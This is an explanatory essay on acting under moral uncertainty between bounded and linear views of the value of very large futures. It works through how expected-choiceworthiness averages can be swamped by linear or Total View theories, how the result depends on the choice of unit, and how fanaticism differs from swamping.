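# Moral uncertainty between bounded and linear views of value, and whether linear views swamp

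## Bounded value, linear value and being unsure between them

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, rather than about the facts. A person can know exactly what a donation would buy and still not know how much she owes to strangers. Some moral uncertainty concerns the value of very large futures. On linear views, the value of a future grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use in it, so a second flourishing galaxy adds as much as the first. On bounded views, value levels off, and past a certain size more of a good thing adds almost nothing. Philosophers have proposed several procedures for acting under moral uncertainty, and these lead to very different choices when someone is unsure between linear and bounded views.

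Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill illustrate the disagreement between bounded and linear views with a choice in *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay published by the research group Forethought. One option is a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" that never spreads beyond our solar system. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them extremely happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. The other option is a 0.001% chance of a flourishing civilization across the whole reachable universe, with human extinction otherwise.

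Most people would presumably take the utopia. On a linear view, the gamble is better by an enormous margin, which depends on the size of the reachable universe.

### The reachable universe

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies eventually move out of reach of anything sent from Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a light signal leaving today could reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere holds about 20 billion galaxies, under 5% of those we can currently observe, and Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same count. This count assumes the standard cosmological model and travel at the speed of light. A spacecraft travelling at a constant half of that speed would get half as far, so it could reach only an eighth of the volume, or roughly 2.5 billion galaxies.

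Other counts of reachable galaxies are lower. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a star-spanning civilization could launch a settlement of the entire reachable universe relatively easily. A LessWrong thread on the paper's claims gives the number of galaxies within reach as 4.13 billion at 99% of light speed, 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. These figures fall faster as speed decreases than Ord's rule implies. Ord notes that a coasting craft loses speed as space expands, which may explain part of the difference.

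Star counts vary too. Moorhouse and MacAskill use 10²² stars for the affectable universe, while Gott and colleagues estimate in *A Map of the Universe* that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹. These differences matter little for the opening choice, because an error of a factor of five, or even of several hundred, is tiny compared with the seventeen orders of magnitude between the two options.

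### What a number for value means

A theory of which outcomes are better than which, and by how much, is an *axiology*. The "by how much" needs explaining, since nobody has a meter for the goodness of futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow the standard answer from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It starts from a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The ranking has to meet four conditions:

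- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of some third outcome leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a ranking meets these conditions, some value function v assigns numbers to outcomes so that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its probability-weighted average of v is higher.

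We can measure the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. To find the value of a future F, we compare having F for certain with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The value of F is the p at which the two options are equally good. For example, someone who would trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for this gamble only if p were at least 80% values the utopia at 0.8.

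Those two anchors are conventions. Multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding any constant leaves the ranking of all prospects unchanged. Extinction at 0, utopia at 0.8 and the best feasible future at 1 could equally well be 100, 900 and 1,100. Only ratios of differences stay the same. On both scales, the step from extinction to utopia is 0.8 of the step from extinction to the best feasible future. Calling one future "twice as good" as another therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise set their zero and the size of their degree by convention.

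The method excludes anyone who thinks that certain futures are incomparable, because they reject completeness. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that completeness is a substantive assumption. The method does not exclude people who believe in moral rules against certain acts. They can consistently hold that a gamble is better than a sure thing and that nobody may take it, because it is wrong to run such risks with other people's lives.

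### Two formulas

Let x be the amount of resources well used in a future, counted in star systems. A *linear view* is one on which the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available, without limit:

v(x) = kx

The positive constant k only sets the unit. A *bounded view* is one on which value can approach a finite ceiling but never pass it. A simple curve of that kind is

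v(x) = 1 − exp(−x/s)

The ceiling is 1, and s sets the *saturation point*, the scale at which a future already has most of the value any future could have. The formula gives 0.63 at x = s and 0.95 at x = 3s, so increasing x beyond that can add only about 0.05 more.

Neither formula includes suffering, which complicates bounded views in particular. The formulas also don't cover every way value could depend on resources. Value might grow faster than resources, or grow ever more slowly without any ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill set both possibilities aside because they consider them less plausible than linear and bounded views.

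For the opening choice, we treat the common-sense utopia as one star system used well and the best feasible future as all 10²² used well. We set k to 10⁻²² on the linear view, so that the best feasible future has a value of 1, and s to one star system on the bounded view.

| | Linear view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia for certain | 10⁻²² | 0.63 |
| 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, otherwise extinction | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
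| Star systems needed for half the value of the best feasible future | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.69 |

Measured from extinction, the gamble is 10¹⁷ times as good as the utopia on the linear view. On the bounded view the utopia is about 63,000 times as good as the gamble. Two people could disagree this sharply while agreeing on every fact about the universe and on everything that makes a life go well. (The gamble scores the same in both columns only because both scales put its prize at 1.)

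The linear view appeals to people who think that a flourishing life is worth no less because others are flourishing far away. On this basis, Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that failing to settle even the Virgo Supercluster, which he estimates has 10¹³ stars and room for 10²³ biological humans, would be an immense loss. Defenders of bounded value find what the linear view implies about the opening choice incredible. They accuse it of *fanaticism* (some call it recklessness), which means preferring an arbitrarily small chance of a good enough outcome to any finite good that is certain.

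### Mostly-great futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the "best feasible future" as any future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go, using the probabilities that someone much better informed than anyone today would assign. It is less good than the best conceivable future. A *near-best future*, or eutopia, has more than 0.9 of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has more than half. The percentile is judged separately on each moral view, so two people may mean quite different futures by "best feasible".

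On the linear view, a civilization must make good use of about 10 billion galaxies for its future to count as mostly great. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the available value. On the bounded view in the table, making good use of about two-thirds of one solar system is enough for a mostly great future.

A move from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth exactly as much as a move from 45% to 55%, so the halfway mark has no special significance. A future with a low score need not be bleak. In an EA Forum *Better Futures* discussion thread, Fin Moorhouse warns against picturing a future at a hundred-thousandth of the best as barren or hollow, since our own world with all its pain removed might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

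Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view *fussy* if few futures count as mostly great on it, and *easygoing* if many do. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes as such. A view is fussy if, under those assumptions, mostly-great futures are very unlikely by its standard, say less than 1% likely. Linear views are fussy about both the size of a future and how it uses its resources. The very best uses probably yield far more value than almost all the others, so a universe full of free and happy people could still fall well short. A low ceiling on value relaxes both demands, since a civilization that uses its resources inefficiently can make up the difference by using more of them. Even so, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most bounded views are fussy for other reasons.

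The classification affects priorities. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes an 80% chance that humanity survives the century and an average surviving future worth 10% of the best. Removing all the risk would then add 2% of the best feasible value, while perfecting every surviving future would add 72%, or 36 times as much. If the average surviving future were instead worth 90%, as it might be on an easygoing view, removing the risk would add 18% and perfecting the surviving futures would add 8%, which reverses the priorities.

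### Choosing while unsure

More thought may not settle the matter for someone drawn to both bounded and linear views. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, doubt that thinking about ethics should leave anyone close to certain. Ethics is difficult, and people who have thought equally hard about it disagree. People are also overconfident. In the psychological research that the book cites, subjects who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time.

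The book's default rule for acting under such uncertainty is to *maximize expected choiceworthiness*, or MEC. An option's *choiceworthiness* is the strength of reason to choose it, according to a given moral theory. On a theory where only outcomes matter, choiceworthiness is expected value; other theories may add duties or prohibitions. To apply MEC, one multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory (degree of belief, from 0 to 1), adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

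*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) gives a small-scale example. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would either save Anne but leave her disabled, with a welfare of 50, or cure Charlotte completely, with a welfare of 100. Giving each patient half would save both, with a welfare of 49 each. Susan is sure that welfare adds up across individuals, but she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

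| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness at 50% credence in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Under MEC, Susan splits the drug, even though she is certain that splitting is not the best option on the true theory. MEC favors splitting as long as her credence that chimpanzees have full value is between about 2% and 96%. If she acted on whichever theory she found more likely, she would never split. MacAskill and Ord regard that as reckless because it risks a grave wrong to avoid a slight one.

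Their positive argument is that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts, for which maximizing expected value is the standard rule. Suppose that Sophie will not eat a person and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. They say it would be bizarre if her decision about dinner depended on which it was.

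MEC applies, however, only where one can make *intertheoretic comparisons*, claims about how a difference in value on one theory compares in size with a difference on another. Susan can make them because Anne's welfare counts the same on both of her theories. A linear and a bounded view of the future have no such obvious point of comparison, and their formulas alone cannot supply one, because each value function has an arbitrary unit. One response is *normalization*, a rule for putting theories on one scale by equalizing some feature of them, such as their range or their variance. Another is to look for a case on which the two views plausibly agree. If a first flourishing solar system is worth the same on both, the millionth adds as much as the first on the linear view and practically nothing on the bounded one. In choices about very large futures, far more is then at stake on the linear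 view. This can lead to *swamping*, in which one theory settles nearly every choice because so much more is at stake on it, even when credence in it is low.

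## How a weighted average comes to follow the linear view

Consider someone with credence p in the linear view and credence 1 − p in the bounded view who wants to apply MEC. To put the two views on one scale, suppose they agree on the value of the first small unit of good, such as curing a village of malaria. (Whether they really do is a separate question.)

The bounded curve, 1 − exp(−x/s), rises at a rate of 1/s when x is close to zero. The linear view's constant k must therefore be 1/s as well, which makes linear value x/s. The weighted average is

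V(x) = p(x/s) + (1 − p)(1 − exp(−x/s))

Extinction still has a value of 0. The best feasible future no longer has a value of 1, because the linear part keeps growing.

### Where the linear part takes over

Each extra unit of resources adds value at the rate

V′(x) = (1/s)[p + (1 − p) exp(−x/s)]

At the very beginning the two parts contribute in proportion to credence. With p at 1%, the bounded part supplies 99% of the value of the first extra unit. After that the bounded part shrinks exponentially while the linear part stays the same. They are equal when p = (1 − p) exp(−x/s), which happens at

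x = s ln((1 − p)/p)

Beyond this crossover, most of the value of any further increase comes from the linear part. The crossover comes at about 2.2 saturation scales (multiples of s) for a credence of 10%, 4.6 for 1%, and 13.8 for one in a million. Because of the logarithm, cutting a small credence by a factor of ten delays the crossover by only 2.3 saturation scales.

The bounded part of the weighted average is larger at first, so the linear part dominates the total only when the quantity being valued is large enough. With 1% credence in the linear view, the two parts are equal when that quantity reaches 99 saturation scales.

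Apart from a constant, V is the "linear plus exponential" or linex function, which economists already use to describe attitudes to wealth. It has a property that Bell (1988), in *One-Switch Utility Functions and a Measure of Risk*, proposed as reasonable for financial gambles. As Denuit, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2011) explain in *When Ross Meets Bell*, a cautious person may prefer a safer gamble to one with a higher average payoff while she is poor, but she switches to the higher average as she gets richer and never switches back.

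Resources already in good use correspond to wealth here. Suppose a civilization can either add one saturation scale of good for certain or take a 1% chance of adding a thousand. With 1% credence in the linear view, a civilization starting from nothing does better with the sure option, which has a weighted average of 0.64 against 0.11 for the gamble. The gamble is better whenever the civilization already has more than about 1.9 saturation scales in good use.

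### Half of everything

Suppose all the resources within reach, X, amount to 10¹⁰ s. With 20 billion reachable galaxies, the saturation scale s is then two galaxies, far above the single star system assumed earlier. The true value of s is uncertain. At 1% credence in the linear view, the linear part of the best feasible future is worth 0.01 × 10¹⁰, or 10⁸, and the bounded part is worth 0.99.

A mostly-great future needs more than half of that total. On the linear view alone, it would have to make good use of 5 billion saturation scales' worth of resources. With 99% credence in the bounded view, the requirement falls by only about 50 saturation scales, to 4,999,999,950, so the standard for a mostly-great future is practically the same as it is for someone certain of the linear view.

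The bounded part matters as much as the linear part only when p(X/s) falls to about 1 − p. This happens when p is roughly s/X, which is one in ten billion in this example.

| Credence in the linear view | Linear part of the best feasible future | Bounded part | Resources needed for a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁸ | 0.99 | 50% of X |
| One in a million | 10⁴ | 1 | 49.995% of X |
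| One in a billion | 10 | 1 | 45% of X |
| Two in ten billion | 2 | 1 | 25% of X |
| One in ten billion | 1 | 1 | 20 saturation scales |
| One in a hundred billion | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 saturation scales |

The requirement barely changes as credence falls from one in a hundred to one in a billion, then drops sharply. Halving the credence between the fourth and fifth rows cuts the requirement from 2.5 billion saturation scales to 20. At that point the bounded part makes up half of all available value, and a civilization can collect nearly all of that half with a tiny share of its resources.

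A credence as low as one in ten billion seems hard to justify for a view that serious philosophers hold. A lower saturation scale makes the problem worse. If s is one star system, X/s is 10²². For someone with 1% credence in the linear view, the weighted average is then 0.64 for the guaranteed common-sense utopia and 10¹⁵ for the 0.001% chance of a flourishing universe, so on this approach she should take the gamble. She should keep the utopia only if her credence in the linear view is below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

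### Changing the unit

All of these results assume that the two views agree on the first small unit of good. Suppose they agree instead on the value of the whole reachable universe, used well. Linear value is then x/X, and the average becomes

V(x) = p(x/X) + (1 − p)(1 − exp(−x/s))

The best feasible future now has a value of 1, and the linear part supplies only p of it. At 1% credence in the linear view, a mostly-great future needs 0.70 saturation scales of resources, compared with 0.69 on the bounded view alone. The common-sense utopia is again better than the gamble, by a factor of about 60,000. The credences and the facts are the same as before, so the results differ only because the linear view's unit has changed by a factor of s/X.

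Forethought's essay on eutopia uses this second unit in an example where someone divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views, one linear and two with a ceiling on positive value. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the other two. The average is 0.53, so the utopia counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this choice of unit entirely arbitrary.

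In the weighted average, multiplying the linear view's unit by some number has the same effect on the ranking of prospects as multiplying the odds p/(1 − p) by that number. A person who has 1% credence in the linear view and matches the views on the first small unit will therefore agree about every choice with a person who has 99.999999% credence in it and matches them on the whole universe. The claim that the linear view dominates "even at low credence" therefore presupposes a choice of unit.

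The same reversal can happen with other moral views. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and has 1% credence in an absolutist view that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If saving a life has the same value on both views, lying is infinitely bad on the absolutist view, and under MEC Doug should not lie, however small his credence in absolutism. If lying is equally wrong on both views, saving lives has almost no value on the absolutist view, and Doug should lie.

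Someone unsure which unit is right could spread her credence over both. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, finds it somewhat plausible that the unit with higher stakes would still determine most choices, but worries that this becomes fanaticism if credence in that unit is very small. In our example, if the first unit has a 1% chance of being right and the second has 99%, the linear part is still about a million, while the bounded part is below 1. But this calculation fixes the bounded view's unit and lets the linear view's vary. If we instead fix the linear view's unit and let the bounded view's vary, the bounded part supplies about 99% of the value of the best feasible future. To average over units, we therefore have to make another choice of the same kind, about which view's unit to fix.

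Even under the second unit, the linear part supplies most of the value of any increase in size past about 28 saturation scales, because the bounded part has almost nothing left to add. If every option lies beyond that size, the linear view will usually determine the choice between them under either unit. But under the second unit, everything beyond 28 saturation scales is worth at most 1% of the total, so it cannot justify much risk to the rest.

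### Growing populations

In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord reach a more general version of the swamping result. A population axiology ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. On the best known one, the Total View, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, past, present and future. If average well-being stays the same, value grows in proportion to the number of people, so the Total View is linear in population.

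Greaves and Ord compare it with several rivals:

- On the Average View, only average well-being matters.
- On variable value views, value depends on average well-being multiplied by a function of population size that rises towards a ceiling. These are bounded views with people in place of star systems.
- On presentism, only past and present people count.
- On necessitarianism, only people who will exist whatever we choose count.

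They apply MEC to axiologies and call the resulting rule maximizing expected moral value. They show that, for any credence in the Total View above zero, the option ranked higher on the Total View also has the higher expected moral value once populations are large enough.

The simplest of the three cases is adding one person whose life is worth living but whose well-being is below the average. On the Total View, this adds that person's well-being, however many people already exist. On the Average View, it lowers the average, but by less and less as the existing population grows. On all the other rival views, the difference in value is zero or shrinks towards zero. If enough people already exist, adding the person is therefore better in expectation.

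Someone who splits her credence between the Total View and the Average View follows the Total View when the population is large and is more likely to agree with the Average View when it is small. Defenders of variable value views wanted the opposite, a theory that behaves like the Total View for small populations and like the Average View for large ones.

In the second case, an action slightly benefits people alive now but might cause human extinction. In the third, people alive now make sacrifices so that later generations can settle other planets. On the Total View, the amount at stake in both cases grows without limit as the possible future population grows. Some rival views favor the risky action or oppose settlement, but only by an amount below some finite limit. Once the Total View's preferred option ranks higher by expected moral value, increasing that population further never reverses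 the ranking.

Greaves and Ord's result covers only theories that can rank every pair of outcomes without cycles and that give a meaning to the size of a difference in value. It excludes theories on which an outcome's value depends on which outcome is actual. It also assumes that average well-being stays fixed as the population grows, and that the exchange rate between theories, whatever it is, does not change with population size.

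Setting the linear view's unit by the whole reachable universe avoids the result because it doesn't meet that last condition. A unit of 1/X shrinks as X grows, so the exchange rate changes with the size of the future. With any fixed rate, the Total View dominates again once the population is large enough.

A theory could avoid being outweighed by the Total View in the extinction case only if its preference for the risky action grew without limit as the threatened future population grew. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory has this feature, with the partial exception of *critical-level views*. On these views, adding a person improves the world only if her well-being exceeds a set level, and value is again proportional to numbers. The Total View is the version with a critical level of zero. Credence in several critical-level views has the same effect on the weighted average as credence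 in one view with an intermediate level. For example, 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a view with critical level α have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with critical level α/5.

Strictly speaking, then, this combined critical-level view governs choices about very large populations. It usually favors survival and settlement. But if the extra lives would be mediocre, or if someone has a lot of credence in a very high critical level, it would oppose larger populations and swamp the other theories just as thoroughly.

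Greaves and Ord also estimate whether real populations are large enough. For simplicity, they compare the Total View with a single person-affecting theory, on which only the well-being of existing people counts. They assume that both theories assign the same value to a given benefit to an existing person, which is similar to assuming that they agree on the first small unit of good. They suppose that humanity can expect another million years with seven billion new people per century, and that the present generation could cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being. The Total View then favors the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting theory opposes it, so the weighted average favors the sacrifice if credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of credence in the person-affecting theory.

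For space settlement, Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 new planets, each inhabited for 200,000 years by a population a tenth the size of Earth's, with half its quality of life. In exchange, quality of life on Earth falls by 10% for a century. The total gain is 100 million times the loss. They stress that these numbers are very speculative, but with a ratio this large, the numbers could be far off without changing the result. The result is more sensitive to the choice of unit. Under methods that equalize some structural feature of the theories, such as range or variance, they conclude that the Total View may or may not dominate, depending on the details.

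### The effective Repugnant Conclusion

Many philosophers reject the Total View because it implies what Derek Parfit named the *Repugnant Conclusion*. For any population of very happy people, however large, the Total View ranks some much bigger population higher, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Someone who rejects the Total View but keeps a little credence in it may not avoid a similar conclusion. Greaves and Ord define the *effective Repugnant Conclusion* as the claim that, for any happy population, a morally uncertain person should rank some population of barely worthwhile lives higher.

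Because of critical-level views, maximizing expected moral value strictly implies only a weaker version of the conclusion, in which the lives in the bigger population are barely above the person's combined critical level. Greaves and Ord admit that this will comfort few people, since the two versions hardly differ for someone whose combined level is close to zero. Choosing different units does not avoid the conclusion either, because the conclusion concerns populations of any size, including ones far too large to exist.

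They do think the effective version is somewhat easier to accept than the original. On most rival theories the happy population is better by a modest amount, while on the Total View the enormous population is better by an amount that grows without limit. A person could see why the stakes should sway her and still believe the happy population is really better.

In considering whether these results count against maximizing expected moral value, Greaves and Ord treat the effective Repugnant Conclusion differently from the cases about extinction and settlement. They compare these practical cases to home insurance, which people sensibly buy even though they will probably never make a claim. They think nobody should have credence much below 1% in the Total View and its relatives, because every alternative faces difficulties. They also point out that most people already think extinction would be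 very bad, so the recommendations override only mild preferences.

They see the effective Repugnant Conclusion as more like *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet, and under expected value theory you should hand it over. It follows from any credence above zero and is widely considered repugnant. They think it gives some reason to modify the rule, but only for extreme combinations of tiny probabilities and huge stakes. Still, they say rejecting the rule because of the practical cases would not be unreasonable.

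The insurance comparison works less well for the choice between a common-sense utopia and a 0.001% chance of a flourishing universe. Although credence in the linear view may be just as respectable as credence in the Total View, giving up a guaranteed utopia for almost certain extinction overrides a very strong preference, and people rarely buy insurance that costs nearly everything they own.

### Swamping without fanaticism

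Writers often use "fanaticism" for swamping too. For instance, Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024) uses "finite fanaticism" for cases in which a theory with low credence and enormous finite stakes determines what MEC recommends. Swamping and fanaticism are worth distinguishing because they have different causes.

Swamping concerns the stakes in an actual choice, and whether it happens depends on the credences, the unit and the ratio X/s. The mixture formula can be fanatical even in choices where the linear view doesn't swamp, because fanaticism concerns what someone would prefer if payoffs could be as large as we like. The formula is fanatical whenever p is above zero, whatever the linear view's unit, because its linear part is unbounded. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about moral uncertainty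 without comparing the stakes on different theories.

Fanaticism can occur without swamping. Suppose credence in the linear view is 10⁻³⁰, the views agree on the first small unit, and X is 10¹⁰ s. The linear part of the best feasible future is then worth 10⁻²⁰, and 0.69 saturation scales of resources are enough for a mostly-great future. Someone with this credence is still a fanatic in principle, because she would trade the best feasible future for a one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁷ saturation scales of good. No one could offer her that trade, since it requires 10²⁷ times what the reachable universe contains.

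Swamping can also occur without fanaticism. Suppose a second bounded view replaces the linear one, and that it agrees about the first small unit but has a saturation scale of X and a ceiling of 10¹⁰. At 1% credence, it contributes about 6 × 10⁷ to the value of using the whole reachable universe well, while the original bounded view contributes 0.99, so it swamps the original almost as completely as the linear view did. But the average now has a ceiling of about 10⁸, so no prize, however large, could make a chance below one in 100 million better than a guaranteed good worth 1.

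## Where the bound lies, and when a bounded view acts like a linear one

The bounded curve used so far, 1 − exp(−x/s), starts at zero and counts only what our own civilization does with its resources. If other civilizations exist, a bounded view must either count their achievements towards the bound or ignore them. Forethought's essay on eutopia distinguishes these options. A *universe-wide* bound limits the value of everything that ever exists, while a *difference-making* bound limits only the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that views with a universe-wide bound are linear in practice.

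Both bounds are different from a limit on resources. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue from the speed of light and the physics of information that any decision can affect only a finite amount of value. Such limits cap how much anyone can achieve but do not turn a linear view into a bounded one.

### A bound on the whole universe

Let W be the amount of resources well used elsewhere, whatever we do, and let d be the amount humanity adds. On a universe-wide view, our contribution is worth f(W + d) − f(W), where f is a curve that levels off. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so for small d

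f(W + d) − f(W) ≈ f′(W)d

The slope f′(W) is the same for all our options, so it cancels when we compare them, and they rank as they would on a linear view.

Our contribution may well be small. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that the observable universe has about 20 times as many galaxies as we could reach, and that the whole universe must be at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part. The whole is therefore at least 154 times the size of the reachable part. If life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of life should be out of our reach, although they stress that alien civilizations are speculative.

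Suppose the saturation scale s equals the resources of 154 reachable universes. Using all reachable resources then adds only 1/154 of s to the total, which lowers the slope of the exponential curve by about 0.6%. A mostly-great future needs 49.9% of the reachable resources, compared with 50% on a linear view.

If s is small, a large background may not be enough. On the exponential curve, our contribution is worth

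exp(−W/s)[1 − exp(−d/s)]

On the exponential curve, the background appears only in the first factor, which shrinks the value of every option equally. If s is one star system, the first 0.69 star systems still supply half the value available to us, however much exists elsewhere. The curve x/(x + s) has the same ceiling but flattens more slowly. With the same s and 153 reachable universes' worth of resources in good use elsewhere, a mostly-great future on this curve requires 49.8% of what we can reach. The linear approximation is accurate only when d is small compared with the distance over which the slope changes, which is s on the exponential curve and W + s on x/(x + s).

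On the second curve, the view has a linear shape but tiny stakes. Making good use of the whole reachable universe would add about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ of the ceiling, while one star system in an otherwise empty universe would add half of it. If someone puts this view on a common scale with others by assuming that they all agree on the value of the first good thing in an empty universe, the view will have almost no effect on her weighted average. If she instead assumes that they agree on the value of a good we could do today, she matches their slopes at W, and the view counts as much as an ordinary linear view.

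The tiny stakes are also hard to accept in themselves. *Infinite Ethics* gives the example of a hundred thousand other planets whose civilizations had their own holocausts. Earth's would then be a smaller share of the universe's suffering, but just as terrible in absolute terms. Someone who thinks disvalue is bounded across the whole universe cannot fully agree, because on her view the other holocausts also reduce the absolute amount of disvalue that Earth's adds.

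These calculations also assume that W is known. Suppose someone accepts the second curve, with s at one star system, and has 1% credence that the rest of the universe is lifeless. If it is lifeless, one well-used star system is worth half the ceiling, so this possibility adds 0.005 to the expected value. The other 99% of her credence adds at most 4 × 10⁻²⁷. A mostly-great future then needs only about one star system, so her universe-wide view is easygoing about scale. The case for treating universe-wide views as linear is much stronger when s is far larger than everything we can reach, because such a view is nearly linear whether or not we are alone.

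### Large background populations

Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result: as the number of people our choices cannot affect grows, the Average View and variable value views come to agree with a critical-level view. The critical level is the average welfare of that background population, so these views need not come to agree with the Total View. If happy alien civilizations make up most of the background population, adding people who are merely content could make the universe worse. If small, short-lived animals make up most of it, the critical level is probably close to zero or slightly negative.

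To see how large the background must be, Tarsney and Thomas work through an example using the Average View. The present generation has 10¹⁰ people with a welfare of 1. Unless a catastrophe occurs, which has a 50% chance, 10¹⁷ future people will live with an average welfare of 2. The background population has an average welfare of 0. Their exchange rates imply the following trade-offs:

| View and background population | Cut in catastrophe risk that justifies giving up 2% of present welfare |
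|---|---|
| Average View, no background | 1 in 100 |
| Average View, 10¹³ | 1 in 200,000 |
| Average View, 10²⁰ | 1 in a billion |
| Critical-level view, any background | 1 in a billion |

10¹³ is a conservative count of Earth's past mammals, weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, and 10²⁰ is in line with the lower bound for all past vertebrates. If humanity stays on Earth, the animals that have already lived here could therefore be enough to make the Average View behave almost linearly. But a civilization of digital minds across many galaxies might contain 10⁵² lives, and only other civilizations could supply a larger background population.

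### A bound on humanity's difference

A defender of bounded value can avoid all dependence on aliens by applying the curve to d alone. Whether the resulting view is nearly linear depends on how s compares with the resources within reach. On the exponential curve:

| Saturation scale, relative to everything within reach | Share of reachable resources needed for a mostly-great future |
|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 49% |
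| Equal | 38% |
| One tenth | 7% |
| One hundredth | 0.7% |

With a very high bound, humanity could never get far enough along the curve for it to flatten. Such a view also loses much of its appeal, since most people who want a bound want a common-sense utopia to count as nearly as good as things can get. That takes a bound low enough for a single solar system to approach. (Even a low bound leaves a view fussy if it counts goods and bads separately, because a tiny share of bads can then keep a future from being mostly great.)

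Moorhouse and MacAskill object that bounded difference-making views violate *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. Russell observes in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* that decision theorists widely accept that a dominating option is at least as good.

An example adapted from *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows how the violation arises. A fair coin determines whether aliens have 10 flourishing star systems or none, and humanity has two plans.

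| | Heads: 10 alien systems | Tails: no alien systems |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A adds | 10 | 10 |
| Total under plan A | 20 | 10 |
| Plan B adds | 0 | 21 |
| Total under plan B | 10 | 21 |

Plan A gives equal chances of a total of 10 or 20, and plan B gives equal chances of 10 or 21, so plan B dominates. But on a difference-making view with s at 10 systems, plan A has an expected value of 0.63 and plan B only 0.44. Even if plan B added a trillion systems on tails, its expected value could not exceed 0.5, because humanity would still have a 50% chance of making no difference. A universe-wide bounded view avoids this result because a better total always has a higher value on that view.

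Greaves and colleagues conclude that anyone with such preferences is not purely benevolent, but they leave open whether the preferences are wrong. They also describe two risk-averse donors who each care about the difference they make themselves. Each can fund a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. Both donors choose the safe project, so together they save four lives and do the harm twice, whereas the two risky projects would have saved four lives and done no harm. This problem would not arise among people who all measure the difference humanity makes from the same baseline, but it could arise between two civilizations that each cared about the difference they made themselves.

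*Better difference-making views* discusses some repairs. One is to sort each option's outcomes from best to worst before measuring differences, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with heads. In the example, plan A would then make differences of 10 and 10, and plan B differences of 11 and 10, which puts plan B ahead. Most of the repairs have the drawback that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available.

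### Not knowing where the bound is

Few people who accept a bound could say whether it lies at one star system or a million galaxies. Suppose value rises in step with resources until it reaches a cap s and then stops, so that v(x) = min(x, s). Suppose also that views with different caps agree about value below their caps. Someone unsure about s then has the expected value

V(x) = E[min(x, s)]

An extra unit of resources at x adds 1 on every view whose cap is above x, and nothing on the others. The slope of the average, V, at x is therefore her credence that the cap is above x. Every view she takes seriously has a cap, but V keeps rising as long as she thinks the cap might be higher than x.

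Suppose she spreads her credence about the cap evenly over the orders of magnitude from one star system to the 10²² within reach. Her median cap is then 10¹¹ systems, roughly one large galaxy. Each tenfold increase in x lowers the slope by only 4.5 percentage points but adds far more resources than the one before, so almost all the expected value comes from the last few orders of magnitude. The whole reachable universe is worth about 2 × 10²⁰ star systems, and a mostly-great future needs 19% of the systems within reach. A 0.001% chance of the best feasible future is worth about 2 × 10¹⁵, compared with 1 for the common-sense utopia. If she extends the same even spread up to 10³⁰ systems, a mostly-great future needs 48% of the systems within reach, close to the linear figure.

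To avoid this, her credence in high caps must fall very quickly.

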